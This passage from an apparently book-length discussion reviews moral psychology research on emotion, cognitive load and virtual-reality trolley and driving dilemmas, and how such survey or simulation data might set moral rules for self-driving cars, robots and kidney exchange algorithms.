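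The second experiment also measured response times. People are slow to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour, because they have to suppress the urge to read it. Greene and colleagues reasoned that people who approve of pushing the man would be slow for a similar reason, since they have to overrule an emotional reaction. Approvals did take longer than refusals in the personal dilemmas, while the two answers took about equally long in the other dilemmas.

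Greene and colleagues described their main result as an "observed correlation" between features of the dilemmas and patterns of brain activity and response time. They said it explained how people judge, not how they ought to. But they also argued that the slow approvals strongly suggested that emotion influenced the judgements rather than merely accompanying them, so their case for a causal effect rested mostly on the response times.

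### The dilemmas that nobody found difficult

McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009), in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, examined the response times one dilemma at a time. Some personal dilemmas offered no good reason for the harmful act, and nearly everyone quickly refused. When McGuire and colleagues removed the dilemmas in which fewer than 5 per cent of people approved, the difference in response time between approvals and refusals disappeared. People still took longer over personal dilemmas than impersonal ones, whichever answer they gave.

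An invented example shows how a few easy cases can create such a difference. Suppose people take 6 seconds over each of ten real dilemmas and approve in half of them. They also refuse five easy cases in 4 seconds each. The approvals average 6 seconds, while the refusals average

(5 × 6 + 5 × 4) / 10 = 5 seconds.

Refusing looks a second faster, although nobody refused a real dilemma any faster than they approved one.

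In his reply, *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* (2009), Greene called the reanalysis "an excellent piece of scientific detective-work" and accepted that the original response times gave his theory no support. Liane Young had already shown him the problem, which was one reason for the 2008 digit experiment. But he argued that McGuire and colleagues had confused the dual-process theory with the definition of a personal dilemma. The theory holds that some feature of the footbridge case, perhaps physical contact or the intention to harm, arouses a strong emotion. It could be right even if the three criteria of 2001 were wrong.

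Greene still had to explain why utilitarian judgements were not slower overall. In the digit experiment, people who often gave utilitarian answers gave them faster than other answers when they had no second task, while people who seldom gave utilitarian answers took longer to give them. He suggested that some additional process speeds up the first group. Baron and colleagues' account of indecision predicts the same pattern without an additional process, because people answer quickly when they lean clearly to one side.

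Moore, Lee and colleagues (2011) defended the distinction with better materials in *In defense of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*. They used 24 scenarios in which killing one person would save several. Each scenario had a personal ending, with direct physical harm, and an impersonal ending, with harm by less direct means. The two endings differed in length by at most two words. Averaged over the published conditions, 35 students at Princeton approved of 55 per cent of the personal killings and 65 per cent of the impersonal ones. For 41 students in Hong Kong, the figures were 44 and 56 per cent.

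A difference of 10 to 12 points is good evidence that directness affects approval. However, Moore and colleagues did not measure emotion, so the experiment does not show why people objected more to direct harm.

### What the scans leave open

Inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region is called reverse inference, and it works well only if the region is seldom active at other times. Suppose a region is active in 80 per cent of tasks that arouse emotion and 60 per cent of tasks that don't. A researcher who thinks it equally likely that a task does or does not arouse emotion, and then sees the region become active, should raise the probability of emotion only to

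0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57 per cent.

Quinlan and Cohen argue that the areas identified in 2001 are active in too many kinds of task to be a reliable sign of emotion. Several belong to the default mode network, which is active when people rest. More recent work links this network to how much detail a person holds in mind rather than to the emotional tone of the experience. People may simply picture a personal dilemma in more detail than an impersonal one.

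However, people can tell without a brain scan that personal dilemmas are upsetting. In a later study of brain-damaged patients, ten healthy raters gave the actions in personal dilemmas an average of 5.9 out of 7 for emotional intensity, compared with 3.0 for impersonal ones. It is harder to show that this feeling changes people's answers, and the 2001 scans compared kinds of dilemma, not people who approved with people who refused.

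Greene, Nystrom and colleagues (2004), in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, did compare brain activity between the two answers. In difficult personal dilemmas, a region associated with cognitive control was more active when people gave the utilitarian answer, approving of the harm. But as Quinlan and Cohen point out, the study reported no matching increase in emotional areas when people refused, and one area associated with emotion was more active with utilitarian answers. The scans are therefore better evidence for a link between approval and control than for one between refusal and emotion.

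### Patients who feel less for others

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six people with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps to generate emotions. The damage had occurred in adulthood, from a ruptured aneurysm or the removal of a tumour. The patients' intelligence was largely intact, but their bodies reacted abnormally to disturbing pictures. Interviews and family reports indicated that nearly all of them had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The study compared them with 12 patients who had damage in other brain areas and 12 people with no brain damage.

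All participants answered 50 questions adapted from the 2001 set. Koenigs and colleagues divided the personal dilemmas into easy ones, on which the comparison groups agreed almost completely, and difficult ones. Abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it was an easy case, and smothering a baby to save a group of people was a difficult one. The odds ratios in the table compare the six patients' odds of endorsing the harmful act with the odds for each comparison group.

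| Dilemmas | Number | Compared with healthy people | Compared with other brain-damaged patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal | 11 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| All personal | 21 | 2.81 | 3.30 |
| Easy personal | 8 | No difference | No difference |
| Difficult personal | 13 | 4.70 | 5.38 |

The patients endorsed the harmful act more often than either comparison group in all 13 difficult dilemmas. Greene's 2009 reply describes this as about five times as many utilitarian judgements, but the figures are odds ratios. If healthy people endorsed 40 per cent of the acts, an odds ratio of 4.70 would mean the patients endorsed about 76 per cent, less than twice as many.

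The patients rejected every act in the easy dilemmas, which the raters had found as upsetting as the acts in the difficult ones. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still know the ordinary rules against harming people and in favour of saving more lives. On this account, they refuse an act when both rules count against it, as anyone else would, but when the rules conflict they lack the emotional response that normally weighs against direct harm.

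Six patients is a small sample, but other researchers have found the same tendency. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists later studies in which people with similar lesions, frontal brain injuries or a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes endorsed more utilitarian options in difficult personal dilemmas. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes work by Moretto and colleagues that used skin conductance to measure emotional arousal. Healthy people who responded more strongly to such dilemmas were less inclined to endorse the harm, while patients with ventromedial damage endorsed it without first showing this response.

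*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory, approved of utilitarian options less often than healthy people, so brain damage does not make people more utilitarian in general. The patients were also more emotionally aroused during the task. Both groups of patients therefore fit the idea that stronger emotion makes people reject utilitarian options more often.

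The main weakness of this evidence is that a lesion can change more than emotion. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, patients with ventromedial damage also tend to ignore people's intentions and judge attempted or accidental harm mainly by its outcome. Someone who attends mostly to outcomes might push the man off the footbridge even if their emotional response to doing so were normal.

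In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. The same kind of patient rejects unfair offers unusually often, as if they felt more emotion, not less. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that altered emotional responsiveness is too simple an explanation for both this result and the dilemma results. Koenigs and colleagues had already proposed in their original paper that such patients feel little for other people but lose their temper when provoked. This is plausible, since the game involves the patient's own money and the dilemmas involve imaginary strangers, but the dilemma experiment did not test it.

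Theorists also disagree about what the patients' choices mean. Moll and de Oliveira-Souza cited them as evidence against the dual-process theory, partly because the damage seemed to include an area that Greene had linked to utilitarian reasoning. Greene answered that the patients had no emotional reaction to overcome and had kept the areas they needed for reasoning. Quinlan and Cohen find little evidence for that answer. A survey designer can accept that weaker emotion changes the choices without settling this dispute, which is about how the brain produces moral judgements.

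The role of emotion in healthy people's judgements is less certain. Horne and Powell (2016), in *How Large Is the Role of Emotion in Judgments of Moral Dilemmas?*, found that dilemmas aroused strong emotions but that these were only weakly correlated with people's judgements. This counts against the view that the most upset people are usually the ones who disapprove. But if a dilemma upset everyone equally, the emotion could still lower approval across the whole group without any correlation between individuals' feelings and their answers.

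### A comedy clip before the footbridge

*Manipulations of Emotional Context Shape Moral Judgment* (Valdesolo and DeSteno, 2006) reports the best-known experiment on incidental emotion. Seventy-nine people watched five minutes of either the comedy show Saturday Night Live or a documentary about a Spanish village, then judged the switch and footbridge cases, which were mixed in with some non-moral questions. Valdesolo and DeSteno expected the good mood from the comedy to offset the unpleasant feeling that pushing the man normally arouses.

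Three of the 38 people who had seen the documentary found pushing acceptable, compared with 10 of the 41 who had seen the comedy. The odds of approval were 3.8 times as high after the comedy. The clip made no significant difference to judgments of the switch case, which nearly everyone in both groups found acceptable.

The result is statistically fragile. The published test gives a p-value just below 0.05, but Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives about 0.07. If one fewer comedy viewer had approved, the published test would not have found a significant effect either. The published group sizes also change without explanation, from 38 and 41 for the footbridge case to 40 and 37 for the switch case.

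Later online replications did not find the effect. In one set, 22.4 per cent of 294 people who had watched comedy said they would push the man, compared with 18.5 per cent of 54 people who had watched a neutral clip. This set is a poor test of mood because the two groups' average mood ratings were almost the same, at 4.5 and 4.3 out of 7, compared with 4.6 and 2.8 in the original experiment. A smaller replication with 51 people did produce different moods, and there the comedy viewers approved of pushing less often than the others. Comedy may still affect responses to the footbridge case, but there is no reliable evidence that it does.

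### Disgust and bad moods

Researchers have tested disgust far more often. People judge a story as more immoral when they find it more disgusting, angering, sad or frightening, according to *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*. But in that study the emotion came from the story itself, and people may be disgusted by an act because they think it is wrong. To test whether disgust itself affects moral judgment, experimenters expose people to something disgusting but unrelated to the act they are judging, such as a bad smell or taste.

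*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015) combined 50 such studies, published and unpublished. Disgust made moral judgements harsher by an average of d = 0.11, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. At that size, the average disgusted person would be harsher than about 54 per cent of the comparison group, instead of 50. The effect was strongest for smells and tastes. Correcting for publication bias, however, reduced the overall estimate to −0.01. The paper also describes 0.11 as an upper limit, because many of the experiments had other flaws that could have produced a difference.

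Participants in these studies rated how wrong an act was, rather than choosing which of two groups a car should save. But if incidental disgust hardly affects how severely people condemn an act, there is little reason to expect it to strongly influence their choices between crash victims.

*When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that mood might change the effect of distraction. The study examined moral hypocrisy, including excusing in oneself what one condemns in others. In the first experiment, 150 undergraduates rated how acceptable everyday transgressions were. Those who were memorising a string such as "f594jn8" rated their own and other people's transgressions almost equally, with a gap of 0.03 points. The gap was 0.50 for those with an easy string to remember and 1.01 for those who had first done a tiring colour-naming task.

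Sun and colleagues tested the effect of a negative mood in two further experiments. Cognitive load again reduced the double standard when people were in a neutral mood, but increased it when they were in a negative one. In a negative mood, neither load nor the tiring task significantly increased the other kind of hypocrisy they measured, failing to act on one's own stated standards.

If this interaction is real, a survey designer could not correct for distraction without also knowing the respondents' mood. In the first experiment, cognitive load reduced the double standard by about 1.5 standard deviations, even though participants rated its interference with their reading at only 2.9 out of 7, compared with 2.1 for the easy string. Rehren's average effect on utilitarian judgements was 0.06, although the two figures are not directly comparable because the outcomes are different. The first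 experiment's effect is surprisingly large for such a mild distraction and needs independent replication.

### How feelings enter survey answers

Integral emotion is likely to be a shared influence, because every respondent reads the same words or sees the same picture. For example, a rule based on the majority of the Hong Kong students in Moore and colleagues' experiment would forbid the personal killings, which had 44 per cent approval, and permit the impersonal ones, which had 56 per cent, although both saved the same people. With only 41 students, neither majority is certain. But if the wider population were divided the same way, the designer's choice between two endings would determine the rule. Respondents might also stand by the distinction between personal and impersonal killings, in which case a rule that ignored it would misrepresent them.

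The Moral Machine is less exposed to this problem than the footbridge case might suggest. Swerving deflects an existing threat from one group to another, so its crashes are impersonal by the 2001 criteria, and patients with ventromedial damage answered impersonal dilemmas much like everyone else. The best evidence that emotion changes moral choices therefore comes from personal dilemmas, which the website hardly contains. A survey about robots that lift or restrain people by force could include many more of them. The website's visitors may still have reacted emotionally to particular victims, such as babies and pregnant women, but none of these experiments isolated the effect of a victim's appearance.

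Incidental emotion is more likely to average out, because a website that collects answers in many countries over many months will reach some people after good news and others after a quarrel. Even if comedy did raise approval of pushing from 8 to 24 per cent, overall approval would rise by only 1.6 percentage points if a tenth of respondents had just watched some.

A mood becomes a shared bias when most respondents are in it at once, as they might be if they all took a survey in the week after a widely reported fatal crash. Most people refused to push the man after either clip, so the majority verdict would stay the same, but the log odds of approval in a fitted model would change by ln 3.8, or about 1.3. At the illustrative weight of 0.7 per life saved, that is nearly the effect of saving two more people.

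Surveys can also create incidental emotion. Valdesolo and DeSteno used only two moral dilemmas because they expected a longer series to spoil the good mood quickly. A visitor to the Moral Machine judges 13 fatal crashes in a row, so feelings aroused by one crash may still be present during the next. Randomising the order keeps this from favouring particular victims, but it does not restore the visitor's original mood. Researchers could test whether the effect matters by comparing answers to the first crash with answers to the same kinds of crash later in the session.

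## Virtual reality and choices that feel real

Nearly all the answers discussed so far came from people who read a dilemma or looked at pictures of it. A virtual-reality simulation can put a person on the footbridge, with the man in front and the trolley coming from behind, and record whether the person pushes. People tend to be more willing to sacrifice one person to save several in such simulations than in text. A machine trained on simulated actions could therefore learn a different rule from one trained on survey answers.

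Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, argue that moral choices depend so heavily on context that an ethical system for a particular situation should rest on decisions people make in that situation. Since researchers cannot stage fatal crashes, the paper favors learning from simulated ones. The philosopher Geoff Keeling (2017) objected to this approach in a commentary published under the same title. The argument also depends on why people might choose differently in a simulated crash. They may see more clearly what is at stake, or they may panic, and only the first would be a reason for a car to copy them.

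### Pushing the man with a joystick

In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 40 psychology students to two groups. One group wore headsets and stood on a virtual bridge behind a large man. A voice warned them of an approaching train and later told them they could save five people on the track by pushing the man. They had ten seconds to push with a joystick or do nothing, while the five shouted for help. The other group read ten dilemmas, including the footbridge case, and had ten seconds to answer each question about that case.

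In virtual reality, 14 of 20 students (70 per cent) pushed the man. Of the 20 readers, four (20 per cent) found pushing morally acceptable, and only two said they would do it. With groups this small, the 50-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points, but a second study with 60 members of the public found a similar gap. In that study, 63 per cent pushed in virtual reality and 10 per cent of readers found pushing acceptable.

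Francis and colleagues tested whether holding a joystick itself encouraged people to push. They had another 40 people answer written dilemmas with either a joystick or a keyboard, and the device made no difference. In the second study, however, the people in the virtual-reality group scored much higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits, a difference that random assignment should produce less than once in a thousand attempts. These scores did not predict who pushed, so they probably do not explain the gap.

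Each person in these studies either read the dilemma or acted in it, so the studies could not compare what a person said with what that same person did. A later experiment by the same group, *Alcohol, empathy, and morality* (2019), gave both versions to the same 48 people after a high dose of alcohol, a low dose or a placebo. Alcohol had no significant effect on responses to either version. The percentages for the three groups imply that 34 people pushed the man in virtual reality and six approved of pushing him in the written version. At least 28 of the 48 therefore pushed him without having approved of it in writing.

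The gap varies between laboratories. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, describes one experiment in which 43 per cent of participants pushed in virtual reality and 31 per cent approved of pushing in text, and another in which the figures were 53 and 18 per cent. But a gap as large as the one in Francis and colleagues' first study would change what a robot does under a majority rule, since it would refuse to push if it followed the readers and push if it followed the people in headsets. In a fitted model, that gap is a difference in log odds of ln 9.33, or about 2.2. At the illustrative weight of 0.7 per life used earlier, changing the medium would have about the same effect as saving three more people.

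### Why the two answers differ

Francis and colleagues explain their result with the psychologist Fiery Cushman's theory that one mental process attaches value to actions and another to outcomes. Pushing people usually ends badly, so the first process attaches a negative value to it out of habit. The second attaches a negative value to the five expected deaths. Seeing the five people in a headset may give that outcome more weight than reading a sentence about them would.

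Some of the evidence in Pucci and Gagliardi's review fits this account. In one experiment, people who faced the dilemma in virtual reality justified their choices by referring to the people involved, while those who read it referred more often to the consequences for themselves. But when Maćkiewicz and colleagues made the deaths of the five easier to see and hear, people did not push significantly more often. If vivid consequences were the main cause, this change should have had some effect.

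The instructions could also explain the gap. In Francis and colleagues' simulation, the voice said, "If you're going to push him, do it now", but added that the choice was the participant's. The philosopher Erick Ramirez, whose criticisms Pucci and Gagliardi summarise, points out that the idea of pushing came from a voice outside the scene rather than from the participant's own reasoning. A person in an unfamiliar headset may take such a prompt as a hint about what the experimenter expects. Playing the same recording to the readers would show how much of the gap the prompt explains.

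### Arousal and the trolley case

In *Affective basis of judgment-behavior discrepancy in virtual experiences of moral dilemmas*, Patil, Cogoni and colleagues (2014) had expected virtual reality to make people less utilitarian. Based on Greene's dual-process model, they reasoned that more vivid scenes would arouse more emotion, which would favour deontological choices. Forty Italians faced four dilemmas, including a version of the switch case, both in text and as animated scenes on an ordinary monitor, in two sessions an average of 102 days apart. After each choice in the animated version, participants watched the consequences, which in the train scene included bleeding bodies on the track.

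The prediction failed. According to Pucci and Gagliardi, participants made the utilitarian choice 95 per cent of the time in the animated scenes and 76 per cent of the time in text. The difference was larger among people who read the dilemmas first. Those who acted in the animated version first tended to give matching answers in text, even though months had usually passed. They may have learned from seeing the consequences, or they may have remembered their choices and wanted to be consistent.

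The animated scenes aroused people more, and higher arousal went with more utilitarian choices. An earlier experiment by Navarrete and colleagues found the reverse association. They put 293 people in a virtual trolley scene. About nine in ten saved the five, but those who were more aroused did so less often. Francis and colleagues found no relation between heart rate and choice in either of their studies.

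Differences in method could account for some of this disagreement. Navarrete and colleagues measured arousal around the moment of decision, whereas Francis and colleagues' readings also covered the seconds in which participants watched someone die. Patil and colleagues compared two media that differ in much more than how arousing they are. Only about 30 of Navarrete and colleagues' participants let the five die, a small group on which to base a correlation. In any case, a survey designer could not use a skin sensor to tell whether emotion had pushed an answer towards or away from the utilitarian side.

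Liu, Dai and Cao (2025), whose study Pucci and Gagliardi also summarise, combined several of these influences in one experiment with 60 people. They varied cognitive load, the medium and whether the dilemma was personal or impersonal. Each row of the table averages over the other two factors.

| Comparison | Utilitarian choices |
|---|---|
| High load / low load | 20% / 33% |
| Virtual reality / text | 36% / 18% |
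| Impersonal / personal dilemma | 36% / 17% |

The medium mattered about as much as the distinction between switch-like and footbridge-like cases. Cognitive load reduced utilitarian choices by 13 percentage points, in the direction that Greene's model predicts. This is far more than Rehren's pooled evidence would suggest, but one experiment of this size does not outweigh the 68 studies in that pool. The overall rate of utilitarian choices is also puzzling, since only 36 per cent made the utilitarian choice in impersonal dilemmas, compared with about 90 per cent in Navarrete and colleagues' trolley scene. In a second experiment, participants who saw pictures of people in pain made utilitarian choices 40 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for those who saw other pictures. Here, feeling for others seems to have made people more likely to choose to save the larger number.

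### One number for each victim

Sütfeld and colleagues wanted a model simple enough to put in a car. They seated 105 people in a virtual car on a suburban road, where two obstacles emerged from fog, one in each lane. The obstacles came from a set of 17 that included inanimate objects, animals, single people and groups. Drivers used the arrow keys to choose a lane and had either four seconds or one second to decide.

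A value-of-life model gives each obstacle a single number. Leaving aside small terms for the starting lane and for a general preference for left or right, the probability of driving into the left lane is

P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_right − V_left)),

where V_right and V_left are the values of the obstacles in the two lanes. The more valuable the obstacle on the right, the more likely the driver is to go left. The researchers fitted one set of values to all the drivers' choices together. With four seconds to decide, the boy received a value of 2.76 and the man 2.12. The difference of 0.64 means that the model expects drivers to spare the boy in 65.5 per cent of such cases.

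This model correctly predicted 91.6 per cent of the choices that the researchers had not used to fit it. A more detailed model, with a separate number for each of the 153 possible pairs, predicted 89.3 per cent, because it had too little data for each pair. A cruder model, which gave all single humans one value and all animals another, predicted 91.2 per cent. So the drivers' choices gave little support for ranking people by age or sex, although Sütfeld and colleagues expect age to matter in a larger sample.

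The high accuracy is probably due largely to easy comparisons, such as a person against an object. Comparisons between two people were rare. The model assigned the man a slightly higher value than the woman, but drivers who had to choose between them hit the man in four cases out of five. The researchers also excluded three people whose choices contradicted the model in more than half of their trials. They may have misunderstood the controls, but the same rule would also exclude anyone who truly held unusual values.

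*Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017; published in a journal in 2019), from the same laboratory, examined choices between people more closely. Only seven of 189 drivers hit two people to spare one, and the same number hit six to spare one. Most spared the younger of two people, even when the adult was kneeling and so no taller than the child. They also drove onto the pavement and hit one person to save a group in the street, although the German ethics commission opposes sacrificing bystanders. When drivers could avoid hitting people by driving off a cliff, they did so most consistently if it saved five or more.

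Faulhaber and colleagues offer these results as a basis for a car's algorithm, but they also raise several difficulties. How people behave does not establish how a machine should behave, and German law forbids weighing one human life against another. Some drivers thought a car travelling at 36 kilometres an hour was too slow to kill anyone, and for that reason one of them hit the group instead of driving off the cliff. Someone who hit an adult to spare a child may likewise have thought the adult was more likely to survive, but a value-of-life model would record only that the child was worth more.

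### Does a traffic dilemma need a headset?

The large gap between text and simulation in the footbridge case did not appear in traffic dilemmas. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, compared realistic driving scenes with written descriptions, and headsets with ordinary monitors. Across all conditions, participants saved children in about 90 per cent of cases, old people in about 10 per cent and women in about 60 per cent. The main preferences barely changed between conditions, though there were too few data to rule out every effect of the headset.

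In the second of their two studies, participants valued old people more highly in the realistic scenes than in the written ones. Some reported needing longer to tell the old figures from the other adults, so the artwork may have caused the difference. If so, a car trained on these scenes would give age less weight because of how an artist drew a face. Participants would share this bias, since they all saw the same figures.

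These results suggest that designers gain little from paying for virtual reality when they write rules for cars, but have more reason to worry about how the choices are presented when they write rules for a robot that can push or restrain people.

### What one second does to a driver's choices

In some trials of the 2017 driving experiment, one lane was empty, so hitting the only obstacle was almost certainly a mistake. Drivers did so in 2.8 per cent of these trials when they had four seconds and in 12 per cent when they had one. With the shorter time limit, the model's accuracy also fell from 91.6 to 80.8 per cent, and the range of the fitted values shrank by half.

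Mistakes alone can shrink the values in this way. If a slip reverses a choice with probability e, a preference that would otherwise decide a share p of choices appears in the data as

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

With e = 0.12, a preference of 90 per cent looks like one of 80 per cent, and 99 per cent looks like 87. The majority choice stays the same, so a car that always spares the more valuable victim would behave as before. But the fitted difference in value drops from 2.2 to 1.4 for the weaker preference and from 4.6 to 1.9 for the stronger one. The stronger preference was about twice the size of the weaker one and is now only a third larger. This would matter for a car that weighed such values against risks. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that a car might, for example, compare the near-certain death of a dog with a 5 per cent chance of injuring a person.

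They could not tell whether hurry also made the drivers' preferences less clear. Their 2019 study found that a time limit of 1.2 to 1.6 seconds weakened the preferences for the young and, less certainly, for women. Pucci and Gagliardi list this as a decline in utilitarian choices, but random errors would produce the same pattern. But the effects of hurry do not always look like random error. In another simulation that Pucci and Gagliardi review, drivers given five seconds sacrificed themselves for a pedestrian more often than drivers given 30, which agrees with what Frank and colleagues found on ordinary screens.

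A simulation that gives people two seconds to respond may hardly measure morality. Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment by Samuel and colleagues in which 32 drivers met five pedestrians in poor visibility. When the alternative was to hit one pedestrian, 43 per cent avoided the five, and only 62.5 per cent did when there was nobody on the other side. The remaining drivers in the second case had no moral reason to hit five people and had presumably failed to react in time.

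Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that an algorithm should make such decisions, because people make them badly in a hurry. This is sensible, but it limits their argument for using data from the context in which the decisions occur. Real crashes usually allow less than a second, so data from exactly that context would consist largely of mistakes. By preferring the choices people made when they had four seconds, they rely on a standard of good judgement as well as on realism.

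### How real the simulations are

Pucci and Gagliardi's review finds a general trend towards utilitarian choices in virtual reality, but its size varies widely between studies. Some researchers used headsets, while others used monitors or projections. Three of the driving studies had 20 participants or fewer. The review also left out preprints and dissertations, and studies that find no difference are less likely to be published in journals.

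Novelty is another problem. Faulhaber and colleagues suspected that some of their younger participants had come mainly to try the equipment and treated the task as a game. But Francis and colleagues found that experience with video games did not predict pushing, and Sütfeld and colleagues found in their 2019 study that it made practically no difference to traffic choices. The samples may also be missing people who take the simulation very seriously, since 15 of the 216 people Faulhaber and colleagues recruited did not finish, either because they felt sick or because they objected to the scenarios.

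Participants also know that nobody will be hurt. Navarrete and colleagues acknowledged that real killings have legal and emotional consequences that simulated ones lack, and described virtual reality as an intermediate step. Ethics may limit how much better technology can help. Ramirez and a colleague argue that if it would be wrong to give people an experience in reality, it is also wrong to give them a simulation that feels just as real. By this principle, a fully convincing footbridge experiment would be unethical.

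The psychologist Dries Bostyn and colleagues came closer to a real choice by using a smaller harm. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, participants believed that five mice would receive an electric shock unless the participants chose to shock a single mouse instead. The shock was fake. Participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations* adds that people tended to focus more on outcomes when the choice seemed real. Virtual reality shifts people's choices the same way in the footbridge case, so this result suggests that headsets and joysticks are not the only cause of the shift.

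### Which answer should a code use?

Simulated actions are probably a better guide than stated judgments for a system that has to predict what people will do. But a moral code is meant to guide conduct, and people do not always approve of what they do. Patil and colleagues cite a study in which participants were more willing to say they would perform a harmful act than to call it acceptable. So someone who pushes the man in a simulation and still believes that pushing is wrong has not revealed a hidden moral principle.

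By Rawls's standard, neither group in the study by Francis and colleagues judged under good conditions. Those who read the dilemma had the advantage of being calmer than those on the virtual bridge, but they may have had only a faint idea of what five deaths would be like, and they had just ten seconds to answer.

The participant's role also matters, because a person steering a virtual car answers as a driver, while a programmer decides in advance for thousands of cars. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a small experiment in which 15 people felt more responsible and distressed when they were driving in a simulated accident than when they were passengers in a self-driving car. Their choices as drivers may partly reflect a wish to avoid guilt, which a self-driving car does not need to copy.

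A better procedure would have people act in the simulation first, then see their written and simulated choices side by side and decide, after a break, which one a machine should follow. Their regrets alone would not show which choice was right. A person can regret an act while still believing it was right, and Pucci and Gagliardi report that paramedics and fire commanders pushed the man about as often as untrained people did but regretted it less.

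In dilemmas about cars, people usually favor saving the larger group whether they read the scenario or experience it in simulation, so a designer can rely on that preference with some confidence. But when the dilemma involves a robot on a footbridge, the majority can favor one option in text and the opposite in simulation. Until people have had a chance to reconcile their own answers, a designer who trains the robot on only one set is making the moral decision personally, even if the data appear to support it.

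## Kidney exchange priorities learned from a public survey

In a kidney exchange, patients trade willing donors who are incompatible with them. Two patient-donor pairs can swap, three or four can trade in a ring, and a donor without a paired patient can start a chain. Surgeons operate on everyone in a ring at the same time so no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney, which keeps the rings short. A large pool still allows too many combinations for people to compare by hand, so exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use algorithms to choose among them.

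Maximising the number of transplants does not always determine who gets them. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three patient-donor pairs. One patient has blood type A and a donor of type B. The other two patients have type B and donors of type A. The first pair can trade with either of the others but not both, so one of the type B patients gets no kidney.

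If the exchange has no rule for such ties, its software determines which solution is used. Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026), in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, complain that this leaves the selection to the "whims of solvers". *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025) describes research in which a general-purpose solver returned some equally good solutions more often than others. An exchange that declines to rank its patients may therefore still favour some of them unintentionally. Freedman and colleagues tried breaking the ties with the public's priorities instead.

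### From survey answers to scores

The researchers first asked 100 people recruited online to name four patient features that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Respondents named age 80 times as a feature that ought to count, health-related behaviour such as diet or drug use 53 times, and general health 44 times. Having dependants came fourth with only 18 mentions, so the researchers kept the first three.

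The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably led more people to mention it, as Freedman and colleagues acknowledge. Age would likely have made the list anyway. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, and almost all brought up age without prompting.

In a second survey, 289 people chose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient was either 30 or 70 years old, had either one alcoholic drink per month or five per day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. These features make eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs. Every respondent judged all 28 pairs, for a total of 8,092 choices.

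They turned the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players. If patient i has score pᵢ and patient j has score pⱼ, the probability that a respondent picks i is

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers set the highest score to 1.

| Patient | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, otherwise healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
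| 30, rarely drinks, skin cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, otherwise healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, otherwise healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks heavily, skin cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drinks, skin cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks heavily, otherwise healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, drinks heavily, skin cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

Take the 30-year-old heavy drinker and the 70-year-old who rarely drinks, both otherwise healthy. The model predicts that the younger one wins

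0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070) ≈ 60 per cent

of the time. The logarithm of the odds is ln pᵢ − ln pⱼ, so this is the same kind of model as the weighted sum of features used for the car survey, except that each kind of patient has a score of its own.

A score measures how reliably people choose one patient over another, not how much more they value that patient's life. The first patient in the table has more than four times the score of the second because few respondents would pass over a patient with no drawbacks. Freedman and colleagues point out that this does not mean saving the first is four times as important.

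### Who gets a match

Survey respondents never had to weigh two patients against three, so Freedman and colleagues use the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring personal features. It then runs again, considering only sets of that size, and picks the one with the highest total score, so favouring a patient never reduces the number of transplants in that round.

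Suppose the two type B patients in the earlier example are the young heavy drinker and the old light drinker. The algorithm picks the younger one every time, although about 40 per cent of respondents would have picked the older one.

Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. About 62 per cent of pairs found a match with or without the scores. All eight kinds of patient did about equally well without the scores, but when the scores were used, patients of the highest-scoring kind found a match nearly twice as often as those of the lowest-scoring kind. The scores made little difference except to pairs that are hard to match, either because the patient has blood type O and can only accept a type O kidney, or because the donor has type AB and can only give to a type AB patient.

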